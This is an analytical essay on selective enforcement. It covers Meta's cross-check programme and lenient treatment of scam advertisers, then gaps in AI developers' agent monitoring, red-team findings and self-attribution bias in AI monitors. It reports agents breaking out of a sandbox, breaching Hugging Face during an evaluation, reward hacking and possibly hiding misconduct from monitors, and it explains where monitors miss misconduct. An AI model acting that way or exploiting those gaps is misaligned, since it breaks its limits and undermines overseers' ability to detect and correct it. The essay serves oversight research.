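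Meta told the Board that it took about 100 million such actions a day. Even if 99% of them were correct, Meta would make a million mistakes a day.

Most of Meta's reviewers are not allowed to apply rules that depend on context or to make an exception for a newsworthy post. Only specialist staff may do so, and only about 0.01% of the content marked for enforcement reached them through cross-check. The Oversight Board therefore called it misleading for Meta to say that the same policies apply to everyone.

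### How cross-check changed the process

When Meta's systems flagged a post from a listed account, the post stayed up and went to a regional team. If that team agreed the post broke the rules, it went to specialists, who could remove it or consult policy, communications and legal staff. A few cases reached senior executives. A post could go through up to five reviews, and it stayed up permanently as soon as any reviewer cleared it.

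Requiring several reviewers to confirm a flag before Meta removes a post reduces wrongful removals but lets more violations through. Suppose two reviewers must agree, and each is wrong about one post in ten, independently of the other. A flagged post that follows the rules has a 1% chance of being removed, because both reviewers must be wrong, while one that breaks them has a 19% chance of staying up, because one mistake is enough. If four reviewers must agree, the chance that a violation stays up rises to 34%.

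In 2021 Meta added a second route to extra review, which covered posts by any user. Software selected flagged posts for another review based on factors such as the likelihood of a mistake, the expected audience and the sensitivity of the account. But Meta did not guarantee that anyone would review the selected posts.

| | Ordinary flagged post | Post chosen by the software | Post from a listed account |
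|---|---|---|---|
| While waiting | No wait | Stays up | Stays up |
| Extra review | None | If staff have time | Guaranteed |
| If nobody reviews it | Meta acts at once | Meta acts after two to four days | Stays up |

Staff reviewed the listed accounts' posts first, although other users often needed the review more. When reviewers looked at posts the software had chosen, 70% to 80% broke no rule. Meta probably removed many similar posts by mistake when the time for review ran out. For listed accounts, the share of posts that reviewers cleared varied between 30% and 90% over a year. At the low end, most of the protected posts broke the rules.

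### Who was on the lists

The lists included politicians, journalists, human rights defenders, celebrities and businesses. Meta states that it listed high-value advertisers partly "to protect revenue", and the Board learned that one criterion was how much an account spent or earned on Meta's platforms. Meta also considered how senior the executives who had to deal with a mistake would be. Until September 2020, most employees could add a name.

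Meta had a team to make sure that all eligible government officials were listed, but no comprehensive system for finding journalists or human rights defenders. The United States and Canada had 9% of Facebook's monthly users but 20% of the listed entities and 42% of the content reviewed through the lists. Meta earned about 12 times as much per user in those two countries as in the Asia-Pacific region. This pattern alone doesn't prove that revenue determined who was listed, because many internationally famous people and companies are American, but the spending criterion is more direct evidence.

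### How long violating posts stayed up

Meta took more than five days on average to reach a final decision on a flagged post from a listed account. The average was about 12 days for posts from the United States and 17 for those from Afghanistan and Syria. One decision took 222 days. Meta told the Board that a post gets most of its views soon after it is published, so removing it after five days prevents little of the harm.

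Meta said the slowest cases concerned less serious violations. But press reports cited by the Board describe a serious case in which the Brazilian footballer Neymar posted intimate images of another person without that person's consent. The video stayed up for more than a day and got 56 million views on Facebook and Instagram. Meta blamed the delay on a backlog. It also confirmed that it had removed the content but had not disabled the account, which was the normal penalty. It later announced a deal for Neymar to stream games exclusively on Facebook.

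Separately from cross-check, Meta had "technical corrections", which automatically blocked enforcement of a particular rule against a particular account. Meta applied about a thousand a day. One sensible use was to protect reputable publishers that its spam filter wrongly flagged for posting often. But Meta admitted that different teams had added corrections to the same accounts until some were exempt from many rules, which it said was inadvertent.

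Meta's general defence is that cross-check prevents wrongful removals and that its reviewers apply the same standards to everyone. It gave the Board examples of posts it had removed by mistake, such as reports by journalists in war zones and photographs of breastfeeding. The Board agreed that such posts need protection, but found that the programme seemed designed more to serve Meta's business interests.

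Meta could not show that extra review made decisions more accurate. It judged the programme by how often reviewers overturned a flag, a measure that counts a reversal as a success even if the reviewer was wrong. The DWP's hit rate has a similar weakness, because it counts a caseworker's refusal as proof that a flag was right.

### What Meta had told the Board

The Board first heard of cross-check in 2021, while it was considering Meta's suspension of Donald Trump. Meta had left the programme out of its submission and described it only when the Board asked whether Trump's account had received different treatment. In its decision that May, the Board asked Meta to publish cross-check's error rates alongside those of ordinary moderation.

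That September the Wall Street Journal described the programme using documents from Frances Haugen, a former employee. According to Tech Policy Press' *Examining Meta's Cross-Check Program*, the article reported that Meta had exempted prominent users from some or all of its rules. Haugen accused the company of repeatedly lying to the Board, but the Board concluded only that Meta had "not been fully forthcoming" and had sometimes left out relevant information or given incomplete answers.

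In *Requesting Oversight Board Guidance on Our Cross-Check System* (2021), Meta then asked the Board to review the programme. Meta fully answered 58 of the Board's 74 questions, partly answered 11 and left five unanswered. It refused to hand over the lists, citing users' privacy. After almost five months, it supplied limited data about each entry, without names. For a quarter of the listed Instagram accounts, the Board could not tell the country, the language or the reason Meta had listed them.

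### How Meta treated suspected scam advertisers

Advertising gives Meta a more direct financial reason to be lenient. In November 2025 Reuters published an investigation by Jeff Horwitz, who also wrote the Wall Street Journal article. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* and Gulf Times' *Internal documents show Meta is earning a fortune* both reprint it. The Gulf Times reprint describes the evidence as internal documents that Meta's finance, lobbying, engineering and safety divisions wrote from 2021 to 2025.

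According to these documents, Meta banned an advertiser only if its automated systems were at least 95% certain of fraud. When the systems suspected fraud but were less certain, Meta charged the advertiser more in its ad auctions. If 100 advertisers each had a 90% chance of being fraudulent, all 100 could keep advertising, though about 90 would be fraudsters. This high threshold protects honest businesses but exposes more people to scams. It would be lenient but not selective if Meta applied it to every advertiser.

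Meta's handling of repeated violations suggests selective enforcement. A small advertiser could be flagged for financial fraud at least eight times before Meta blocked it, while some "High Value Accounts" could collect more than 500 strikes without being shut down.

These numbers may exaggerate the difference, because large advertisers run more ads. For example, eight flags on 100 ads is a rate of 8%, while 500 strikes on 10,000 ads is 5%. The two figures also come from different documents, which may have counted violations differently. A fair comparison would need the number of ads each advertiser ran and the share that broke the rules.

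Other documents give more direct evidence that Meta limited enforcement to protect its revenue. In the first half of 2025, the company did not let the team vetting suspicious advertisers take actions that would cost more than 0.15% of Meta's revenue, or about $135 million. The limit included revenue lost by mistakenly blocking honest advertisers.

Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the documents gave "a selective view that distorts Meta's approach". He said that the 0.15% figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit, and that the higher auction prices were meant to make suspicious advertisers less competitive. He added that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months, though an overall fall would not show that Meta treated large and small advertisers alike. The article does not quote a reply from him about the 500 strikes.

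### Protected accounts for rent

The following month Horwitz and Engen Tham reported that Meta gave accounts controlled by its main Chinese advertising agencies protection similar to cross-check. When automated systems flagged an ad from one of these accounts, the ad kept running until a person reviewed it. That review could take days or never happen. One internal document noted that this gave scammers enough time to reach a huge audience.

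In May 2025 Meta's staff found 800 accounts that had run $28 million of rule-breaking ads in a month. More than three quarters of the spending came from protected accounts. When an employee asked whether Meta would punish the agencies, a colleague answered, "the revenue impact is too high". The enforcement team instead proposed closing accounts responsible for $2.8 million of the ads. Stone said that these figures were not final and that Meta had removed many dozens of accounts.

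This exchange is stronger evidence of selective enforcement than the strike counts because it records why Meta spared the agencies, and the reason was unrelated to whether their ads broke the rules.

The agencies could also pass their protection on to others. Smaller firms rented out the accounts, and Horwitz used some to advertise an investment that supposedly returned 10% a week. The ads ran for a week and reached more than 20,000 people. Meta said its rules barred Chinese partners from working with foreign resellers, and it promised to investigate.

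### When a second look becomes an exemption

The best argument for extra review is that wrongly removing a prominent post harms many people. If Meta deletes a health ministry's warning during an epidemic, millions may miss it. But a scam or threat from an account with millions of followers also does more harm than one from a small account.

Let q be the chance that a flagged post is innocent and R the number of people who would see it while it waits for review. Let a be the harm per person of wrongly hiding an innocent post, and b the harm per person of showing one that breaks the rules. Leaving the post up does less harm than hiding it if:

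q × R × a > (1 − q) × R × b

The size of the audience, R, appears on both sides and cancels out. A large audience is a good reason to review a flagged post quickly and carefully, but not to leave it up in the meantime. Whether to leave it up depends on how likely the flag is to be wrong and how harmful the post would be if the flag is right. If reviewers clear 80% of similar posts, leaving the post up is better unless showing a violation is at least four times as harmful as hiding an innocent post. If they clear only 30%, leaving it up is better only if hiding an innocent post is more than 2.3 times as harmful as showing a violation.

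The formula leaves out some harms, such as the effect on an election if Meta silences a candidate. It also leaves out embarrassment to Meta, which may grow with the account's fame but does not harm users.

The Board reached a similar position without a mathematical argument. It recommended extra review for people whose speech matters to the public, including journalists, candidates and human rights defenders. It said Meta could also include business partners, but should put them in a separate queue and remove those who often broke the rules. It also wanted Meta to hide seriously harmful posts while they were under review.

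Extra review becomes an exemption when a post can stay up indefinitely without a decision, or when a confirmed violation brings a lighter penalty because of who posted it. Cross-check was partly an exemption by this standard. It led to removals, but it set no final deadline for decisions on listed accounts, and Neymar kept an account that Meta would normally have disabled. The protection of the Chinese agencies was closer to a full exemption, because Meta never reviewed some flagged ads and knowingly spared the agencies that ran them.

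### Why outsiders could not see the lists

Someone watching Facebook can see that a celebrity's post is still up, but not why. Meta may have missed it, judged it acceptable, or flagged it and put it in a queue. Listed accounts carry no public mark, and Meta doesn't tell their owners or the people who report their posts that the accounts are listed.

An experiment would not easily reveal the lists either, because a researcher can create ordinary accounts but cannot post rule-breaking material from a head of state's account. Horwitz's test ads show that banned ads could get through protected accounts, but he did not run the same ads through ordinary accounts, so they don't show how much the protection helped.

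Leaks filled this gap by revealing that the lists existed and how staff justified them. Employees wrote the leaked documents for colleagues, which makes them good evidence of what the company knew. But sources and journalists choose which documents to release, and some contain rough estimates or plans that the company never carried out. Outsiders also cannot repeat a leak a year later to see whether anything has changed.

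In response to the Board's questions, Meta disclosed figures on delays and overturned flags that the public had not seen, and explained them. But the Board had to know what to ask and relied on Meta to answer. When the Board had earlier asked about Trump, Meta gave only a brief account of cross-check, and the leaks prompted the full review.

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to submit their reasons for restricting content to a public database, without personal data. Meta also publishes reports under the Act that count account restrictions by country and reason. These sources can show how often Meta enforces a rule, but they do not record the accounts it spares. Researchers also cannot use the database to compare celebrities with other users, because it does not identify who posted the content.

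### What Meta has changed

Meta shortened the delays in 2023. According to the Oversight Board's *Q2 2023 Transparency Report*, Meta said it had cleared the backlog for listed accounts, cut the time to resolve 90% of new cases by 96%, and cut the list of technical corrections by 55%. These are substantial improvements, but the 96% figure leaves out a tenth of new cases, which may include the slowest.

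In its reply to the Board's recommendations, Meta agreed to separate business partners from people listed for human rights reasons where possible. It said it already removed some extremely serious content before the extra review and would continue to. But it refused to mark listed accounts publicly, arguing that this would make them targets and encourage abuse of the system. That concern is plausible for a dissident, but less so for a large advertiser or a government ministry. Meta also refused to publish how many views violating posts gained during review, although those figures would not identify anybody.

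Meta has since tried to make extra review depend less on the lists. According to Meta's *H1 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2025), the company asked the Board in March 2025 how to extend coverage to more users. It then invested further in a system that sends posts back to several reviewers and follows the majority. This could reduce the unfairness without removing protection from people who need it.

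The public still cannot measure the result. *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026) introduced the company's next report in March 2026. An appendix to that report shows that Meta had built systems to track delays and errors but was still checking the figures before deciding how to publish them. By then, regional staff could nominate accounts for the list and recommend removing persistent violators, but Meta had earlier rejected removing an account based on its number of violations alone.

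Meta deleted its public directory of partner advertising agencies shortly before Reuters published the December 2025 article, and said it was reviewing the partner programme. The leaked documents include a plan to cut the share of revenue from scams and other banned ads from 10.1% in 2024 to 6% by the end of 2026. Stone called the 10.1% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" but declined to give a corrected one, so outsiders have no agreed baseline for judging whether Meta has met the target.

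## Which AI agents get monitored inside and outside a developer

Meta kept lists of accounts to treat more gently. An AI developer can end up with similarly uneven enforcement without a list if its monitor covers what agents do through one tool but not through another.

An agent, like an employee, can break rules, for example by publishing something its user wanted kept private. Uneven monitoring probably doesn't wrong the agent as it would wrong a welfare claimant, but some people suffer from misconduct that no monitor saw, and others lose work to false alarms. Uneven monitoring also skews what the developer believes about its models, because the developer learns about misconduct mainly where it checks (the selective labels problem).

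### Why AI models do the reading

An agent's run leaves a transcript, which records what the agent read, the reasoning it wrote down, the commands it gave and the results. People don't have time to read many of these. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that the agents had left about 1,300 transcripts, often millions of tokens (words or parts of words) long. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 English words, or 50 hours of reading at 250 words a minute. Even if each transcript were only a million tokens long, one person reading full-time would need more than 30 years to finish them. METR had AI models do much of the analysis, at a cost of about $400,000.

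A monitor also has to follow the whole run, because steps that look harmless one at a time can add up to something the user would have refused. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for long periods. OpenAI told it to post its results on a benchmark only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the benchmark's instructions called for a post on GitHub, a public site for code. Earlier models had given up, but this one spent an hour finding a way out of its closed test environment to post on GitHub.

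OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that reads each run as it happens. The monitor can halt a session and alert the user, who decides whether the model should continue. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and the company judged everything they missed to be low-severity. But a user waiting for a result has a reason to let the model continue, so identical alerts may lead to different outcomes depending on who receives them.

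### Four automated layers, then people

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published in October, sets out four automated layers, numbered 0 to 3, followed by human responders.

Layer 0 consists of activation probes. While a model works, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, which never appear in its text. A probe is a small classifier that searches these numbers for a pattern that accompanies misconduct. In its simplest form it multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

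score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

Here a₁ to aₙ are the activations. Developers calculate the weights (w₁ to wₙ) and the constant b from labelled examples of good and bad conduct. A high score triggers a flag. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal when models earn a good score by cheating on a task, and describes probes that detect this signal in real time. Probes take little extra compute because the model has already computed the activations.

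Layer 1 is a model that reviews what the agent did, Layer 2 is an investigative agent, and Layer 3 is an automated investigation. Unlike a model that only reads transcripts, an investigative agent can, for example, open the files that the monitored agent changed. It also costs more per case, which is a good reason to save it for runs that already look suspicious.

In the invented example below, each layer examines only the runs that the previous layer passed to it. Out of 100,000 runs, 100 contain serious misconduct.

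| | Runs examined | Runs with misconduct | Share of misconduct passed on | Share of innocent runs passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation probes | 100,000 | 100 | 90% | 5% |
| Model reviewer | 5,085 | 90 | 90% | 5% |
| Investigating agents | 331 | 81 | 90% | 10% |
| People | 98 | 73 | | |

People see fewer than one run in 1,000, and about three quarters of the runs they see contain real misconduct. Despite that high hit rate, they never see 27 of the 100 bad runs, and they can't tell from the 98 runs they do see how many bad ones they missed.

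If the first layer misses more misconduct in some kinds of work than in others, people will see less of it in those kinds of work. Suppose the probes catch 90% of misconduct in ordinary coding but only 45% in some less familiar kind of work. With the same later layers, people would see 73 out of 100 bad runs in ordinary coding and 36 out of 100 in the less familiar work. A reviewer model that judges some agents more leniently than others would add another gap.

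A developer can instead have two layers read everything, and act if either raises a flag. If each independently catches 90% of misconduct, together they catch 99%. They also raise more false alarms and cost more to run. Meta's cross-check did the opposite by requiring several reviewers to agree.

OpenAI tests its monitoring system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and it audits current internal traffic. The recorded incidents include only those that somebody noticed. Audits can find problems that the monitoring layers missed, provided the audits include runs that no layer flagged.

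### What the 99.9% counted

In March 2026 OpenAI reported that it monitored 99.9% of its internal coding traffic. One of its most powerful models reviewed everything each agent saw, wrote and did, and the system sent the more serious cases to people within 30 minutes. The remaining traffic, less than 0.1%, came mainly from custom or local setups, and OpenAI said it was working to monitor those too.

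This is very high coverage of internal coding. But the denominator leaves out customers, agents doing other kinds of work and, to judge by what outside researchers found that July, training runs. An invented company shows how much the choice can matter:

| Agent work | Hours | Hours monitored | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding for staff | 1,000 | 999 | 99.9% |
| Other internal routes | 500 | 400 | 80% |
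| Training runs and evaluations | 2,000 | 0 | 0% |
| All agent work | 3,500 | 1,399 | 40% |

This company could truthfully announce coverage of 99.9% or of 40%.

Coverage also depends on whether the developer counts sessions or hours. If a monitor reads 999 ten-minute sessions and misses one that lasts 40 hours, it has covered 99.9% of the sessions but only about 81% of the hours. Either way, the developer can count only the work it knows about, so a local setup that appears in no record is left out of the total and doesn't lower the coverage figure.

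Even an accurate figure can understate the risk in the gap. Let c be the share of work that the monitor covers, and suppose misconduct is k times as common in the work it doesn't cover. The share of all misconduct that falls outside coverage is then:

(1 − c)k / (c + (1 − c)k)

If monitoring covers 99.9% of the work and misconduct is equally common in monitored and unmonitored work, 0.1% of misconduct happens where no one is monitoring. If misconduct is 100 times as common in the unmonitored work, the share is about 9%. Unusual setups may well be used for unusual work, so misconduct could be more common in unmonitored work, but a developer can estimate how much more common only by checking some of the work it normally leaves unmonitored.

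Two outside researchers, one from METR and one from the non-profit Redwood Research, later spent three weeks examining OpenAI's internal monitoring. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) covers the system as it stood on 21 July 2026, before changes that OpenAI was already making. *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI’s Agent Monitoring* (Cross, 2026) reports that 99.2% of internal traffic through Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, was eligible for monitoring, compared with roughly 75% to 94% of agent traffic from OpenAI's stronger models through a general programming interface.

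"Eligible" is a weaker claim than "monitored", since a run can qualify for review without a monitor having read all of it.

### Training runs and evaluations

In reinforcement learning, a developer rewards a model for completing tasks, often while it works as an agent. The model can take as many actions in these training runs as it would on a customer's job. According to *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI's monitor did not cover these runs when the outside review began.

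Evaluations could also go unmonitored. The break-in at Hugging Face happened during one, and Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, quotes OpenAI's report on the incident to show that the monitor wasn't running. OpenAI estimated that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, but nobody can rerun the event to check. Still, Henry is right that the incident is poor evidence against monitoring, because OpenAI was not monitoring those agents.

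The incident also shows that investigators can lose access to a model's activations when nobody monitors a run live. Henry notes that METR could not query the main model involved, so its staff relied mostly on transcripts. Transcripts do not contain the activations that probes need, so probes have to run while the agent works or during a later replay, if the model is still available.

One reason to monitor agents less closely during training is that they work in sandboxes, closed environments from which they should not be able to affect anything real. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, names containment as the safeguard during research, and alignment tests and close monitoring as the safeguards for internal use. This division is sensible if the sandbox holds, but when it fails, as it did in July, an unmonitored run has no second safeguard.

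If a developer penalises a model during training whenever the monitor flags it, the model may learn to hide misconduct instead of giving it up. OpenAI's October account treats this as a separate problem. A developer can reduce this risk by keeping the monitor's flags out of the reward, but it then has to correct the misconduct in some other way.

OpenAI now monitors every reinforcement learning run and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, one of its strongest models. For those models, this closes the largest gap in the invented table. The capability threshold focuses monitoring on riskier models, since a weaker model can usually do less damage. Applying the threshold takes some judgement, because a model's capabilities change during the training runs that the rule covers.

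OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) treats monitoring during training and during internal use as separate sources of evidence, alongside fixed tests, simulated deployment and adversarial audits. Coverage figures should also be separate for training and internal use, because a model can behave well when it helps staff and still cheat in training, where it is rewarded for higher scores.

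### Monitoring agents that customers run

When a developer monitors agents that customers run, it reads the customers' work. In its September 2026 safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced that it had added misalignment monitoring to all external use of the model with tools, which let the model take actions such as running code. The monitoring system parallels the one OpenAI uses internally, and OpenAI said it required significant computing power.

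This broad commitment covers the work in which an agent can do direct damage. But it applies only to one model's tool use, so it isn't a coverage figure for everything OpenAI's customers do.

Astra's capabilities are a good reason for the expense. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, it is the first model the company rates as Critical for cybersecurity. With the right tools, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

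OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test, informed by the Hugging Face incident, of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model tested without its production safeguards, did so in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. Broad monitoring of Astra is still reasonable, because a rare failure by a more capable model could do much more harm.

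Flag counts are harder to interpret. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misconduct as Sol. But OpenAI's system card for Astra also reports that its monitorability, or how readily a monitor can detect misconduct, is lower than Sol's. If a monitor caught 80% of Sol's misconduct and 40% of Astra's, Astra would receive half as many flags even if the two models misbehaved equally often. The real fall in monitorability may be much smaller, but estimating misconduct rates from flags requires knowing how many cases the monitor misses.

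### Who holds the transcript

Who can monitor an AI agent depends partly on how the customer accesses the model. Individual contracts can restrict monitoring further or allow more of it.

| Route | Who is in a position to monitor | Main reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary account | The developer, during the run and afterwards | |
| Zero data retention contract | The developer, during the run | The customer's data are confidential |
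| Cloud company's service | The cloud company, the developer or both | Customers want their data to stay with a supplier they already use |
| Classified government network | The agency | The work is secret |
| Vetted-access programme | The developer | Approved users do legitimate work that resembles misuse |
| Downloaded model | Whoever runs it | The developer has no connection to the copy |

Under a zero data retention contract, the developer does not keep the customer's inputs and outputs after processing them. A hospital or law firm has good reason to want this, because hackers can steal stored transcripts and courts can order their disclosure. Probes and reviewer models can in principle still check the run as it happens. Later layers are harder to apply, because a person who opens a flagged case the next morning may find no transcript. Human reviewers could therefore cover none of these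 runs even if Layer 0 covers all of them.

A developer could narrow this gap by keeping only the flagged runs. In the invented example with four layers, the first layer flagged 5,085 of the 100,000 runs, and 4,995 of those were innocent. Keeping all 5,085 would sacrifice many customers' privacy to preserve evidence of 90 bad runs. Keeping only the 331 that the model reviewer also found suspicious would expose far fewer customers but lose the evidence of nine of the 90 bad runs.

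Reselling a model through a cloud company splits the records of its use between that company and the developer. OpenAI offers Astra through its own interface and through AWS, Amazon's cloud service. Whether OpenAI can monitor a cloud customer's agents depends on who operates the model and what the contract lets OpenAI read. A customer that leaves its data with a cloud company it already uses has one fewer organisation that could leak it. But OpenAI and Amazon may each miss a pattern that spans both services. If an agent makes the same dangerous mistake at ten customers, five on each service, each company sees half of the cases and may take them for accidents.

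Government work raises a stronger objection to outside monitoring. An intelligence agency can't send secret transcripts to a supplier whose staff lack clearance. It can monitor the agents itself, or it can let the developer install a monitor inside the closed network and have cleared staff review what it flags. Both arrangements protect the secrets, but the developer may learn less about its model's failures there than elsewhere, even though mistakes in that work could do the most harm.

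Vetted-access programmes let approved users, such as security researchers, do things that a developer normally blocks. Someone hired to find flaws in a bank's software will ask for the same things as a criminal, so ordinary checks would flag that person constantly. This is a good reason to relax the monitoring of misuse, which concerns what the customer asks for, but not the monitoring of misalignment, which concerns whether the agent does something its user did not want. A researcher's credentials do not excuse an agent that has permission to test one bank's systems but moves on to another's.

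The developer of a downloadable model can't monitor the copies that other people run. A company that runs its own copy can monitor it more deeply than a customer can monitor a closed model, because it can attach probes to the model's activations. The customer sees the closed model's outputs, tool calls and logs, but generally not its activations. However, each operator decides whether to monitor, so coverage may range from excellent to none across copies of the same model.

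These differences would make enforcement selective even when everyone's motives are good. Suppose an agent in an ordinary account deletes files it was told to leave alone, and another does the same under a contract under which the developer keeps no records. The developer is more likely to investigate the first agent because it has records of what that agent did. Privacy is a much better reason for treating them differently than Meta's wish to protect its revenue from large advertisers, because privacy serves the customers and the people whose data they hold. It would be a weaker defence if the developer offered such contracts only to its biggest customers, or if it also switched off live checks that store nothing.

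### Comparing developers

Anthropic describes much of its internal monitoring in a report on the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4.6 model. A METR staff member tested part of that monitoring for three weeks early in 2026, and METR found that coverage also varied by route (METR, 2026).

The two exercises don't show which company monitors its agents more completely. The Anthropic exercise examined a subset of the company's monitoring and security systems. The OpenAI exercise, several months later, focused on how much agent activity the company monitored and whether agents could interfere with the monitoring. The companies received the full reports (26 pages on Anthropic and 61 on OpenAI), and the public received shorter accounts.

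A company can sensibly withhold the details of a weakness, at least until it has fixed it. The case for withholding coverage rates is weaker. Future models might learn from published rates how closely developers watch them, but a rate for a broad category of work reveals much less than a description of a gap. Publishing the rates also lets developers hold one another to a standard. OpenAI said in March that it wanted to help make such monitoring normal across the industry.

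For a fair comparison, developers would have to use the same unit, such as hours of agent work, and give separate figures for staff use, training, evaluations and each customer route. They would also need to count separately the runs that a probe scored, a model read or that reached a person. An outsider could check these figures only with access to the underlying counts, including some record of unmonitored work.

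## AI monitors that judge their own actions more leniently

Even if a developer monitors everything its agents do, it will enforce its rules selectively if the monitor judges some agents more leniently than others. Coverage figures do not show this leniency because they measure only how much the monitor read.

Developers often use the same model to do a task and to check the result. Coding agents, for example, review their own changes before anyone accepts them. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found that models rate an action as safer or more correct when the format of the conversation implies that they took it. An agent that reviews itself in this way can approve an action that a separate monitor would have flagged.

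### One action in three formats

In a conversation with an AI model, the user and the model take turns. Khullar and colleagues kept the action the same and changed where it appeared:

- In the baseline, a new conversation begins with a user's message that contains the action and asks for a rating.
- In the "previous turn" format, the action appears in the model's own earlier turn, and the user then asks for a rating.
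- In the "same turn" format, the model produces the action and rates it in a single reply.

This resembles the Rotterdam test that changed one entry in a person's file and kept the rest the same. The researchers mainly used four datasets to test ten models that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI released in 2024 and 2025.

| Dataset | The action | What the monitor rated |
|---|---|---|
| Code correctness | A patch (a change to code) for a real software problem | Whether the patch was correct |
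| Code risk | A patch written after reading planted comments that asked for unsafe code | The security risk, and whether to approve the patch |
| Computer use | A step in one of 200 prepared scenarios, half of them involving phishing or scam emails | The risk |
| Confidential emails | Handling a company's email, with the chance to leak documents | The risk |

For the code risk dataset, the researchers kept only patches in which the model had followed the planted instructions, so every patch was insecure. In one setting, the monitor was five times as likely to approve such a patch when the format implied that the monitor had written it.

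Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, but 0 when the leak was presented as its own action. Such reversals were infrequent, but reversals towards harsher ratings of a model's own actions were five to ten times less common. Giving a model more room to reason did not consistently reduce the bias.

The code correctness dataset gives the clearest measure of accuracy, because software tests show which patches work. Khullar and colleagues measured accuracy with AUROC, the chance that a monitor rates a randomly chosen working patch higher than a randomly chosen broken one. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect monitor scores 1.

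| Format | GPT-5 rating its own patches | Claude Sonnet 4 rating GPT-5's patches |
|---|---|---|
| Previous turn | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Same turn | 0.89 | 0.99 |

In the baseline format, GPT-5 scored 0.99 on its own patches. The fall to 0.89 means that it ranked a broken patch above a working one about 11 times in 100 instead of once. The score fell mostly because GPT-5 gave broken patches higher ratings, while its ratings for working ones rose less.

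A fall of this size can make a monitor miss many more broken patches. Suppose the ratings of working and broken patches follow two bell curves of equal width, and the developer sets a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of working patches. The monitor would miss about 5% of broken patches at an AUROC of 0.99 and about 46% at 0.89. Real ratings will not follow these curves exactly, so these percentages are rough.

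### Why a fixed test set misses the bias

Developers usually test monitors on a stored set of actions, often taken by people or other models, because they can label the set once and reuse it for every new monitor. But in the table, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.99 on GPT-5's patches even when the format presented them as Claude's own. A developer who saw that result would conclude that the format was harmless, choose a threshold to suit it, and then get much worse results once the model began to check its own work.

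Khullar and colleagues tested whether the pattern in the table could arise because the format affects Claude less than it affects GPT-5. They had each model rate the other models' patches as well as its own. Ratings generally shifted most when a model judged its own patches, so differences between monitors do not explain the pattern.

The bias sometimes appeared on fixed material too. The computer-use scenarios were all prepared in advance, yet models rated the risks lower when the format implied that they had acted. *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, an earlier version of the research, reports that models forced to click a phishing link rated the click 20% less risky than when they judged it in isolation. But in a separate test on fixed essays about ethical questions, seven of the ten models were on average harsher when the essay appeared to be their own. A fixed test set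 can therefore understate the bias or suggest the opposite bias.

### A preference for one's own style

Models also tend to favour text like their own, which is a different problem. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* found that the better a model could recognise its own text, the more it favoured that text. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), four models judged how well AI agents handled customer complaints, and each most favoured agents from its own model family.

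Part of models' measured preference for their own answers may come from how researchers test for it. A model that got a question wrong may favor a wrong answer when judging, whether or not it wrote that answer. After correcting for this, *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) found that only 51% of initial findings of self-preference remained statistically significant.

Khullar and colleagues compared ratings of the same action, so neither style nor quality can explain self-attribution bias. In their forum post, also titled *Self-Attribution Bias*, they report little sign that models in the baseline format were more lenient towards their own patches than towards other models' patches.

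A label naming the author does not explain the leniency either. When the researchers kept the baseline format but told the monitor that it or another model had written the patch, average ratings typically changed by less than half a point out of ten. *Structured but Fragile* (2026) found an average change of zero when four models rated cybersecurity plans labeled with their own names. But labels can matter in other settings. In *Who Flips?* (2026), models abandoned an answer 7.1 percentage points more often on average when told that they had written the argument against it.

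Khullar and colleagues compare the bias to people's tendency to defend decisions they have already made, but they have not established what causes it in models.

### Judging actions in a new conversation

The practical remedy is to copy the action, and the record needed to understand it, into a new conversation so that the action is no longer attributed to the model. Deleting the words "you wrote this" is not enough if the action still appears in the model's own turn.

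Monitoring in a new conversation takes more computation, because a model that continues an existing one can reuse its earlier processing of the text. The saving is tempting when an agent's transcript runs to millions of tokens. Some methods also depend on the biased format. One is "confessions", in which a developer asks a model to report on its own conduct after a task. Confessions may still reveal misconduct that a separate monitor cannot see, but a confession that reports no misconduct is weak evidence that nothing went wrong.

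The remedy does not remove a preference for familiar style, and a model that overlooked a security flaw while writing code may overlook it again as a reviewer. A different model might catch the flaw, though models from the same family may miss the same things. Khullar and colleagues tested short, simple tasks, so their results don't show how strong the bias is after hours of work, or when a long transcript has been summarized. Newer models may also behave differently.

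### Monitors that miss different kinds of misconduct

A monitor with no bias towards itself can still be much better at catching some violations than others. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models as monitors on 3,010 examples. Each task came with one response that contained misconduct and one that did not. The share of misconduct that monitors missed ranged from under 10% to about 70%.

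Monitors that missed less generally raised more false alarms (correlation −0.54). Some of the variation therefore reflects strictness, which a developer can adjust. But a few monitors, such as GLM-4.7 and Grok 4 Fast, did comparatively well on both measures, so monitors also differ in how well they distinguish good conduct from bad.

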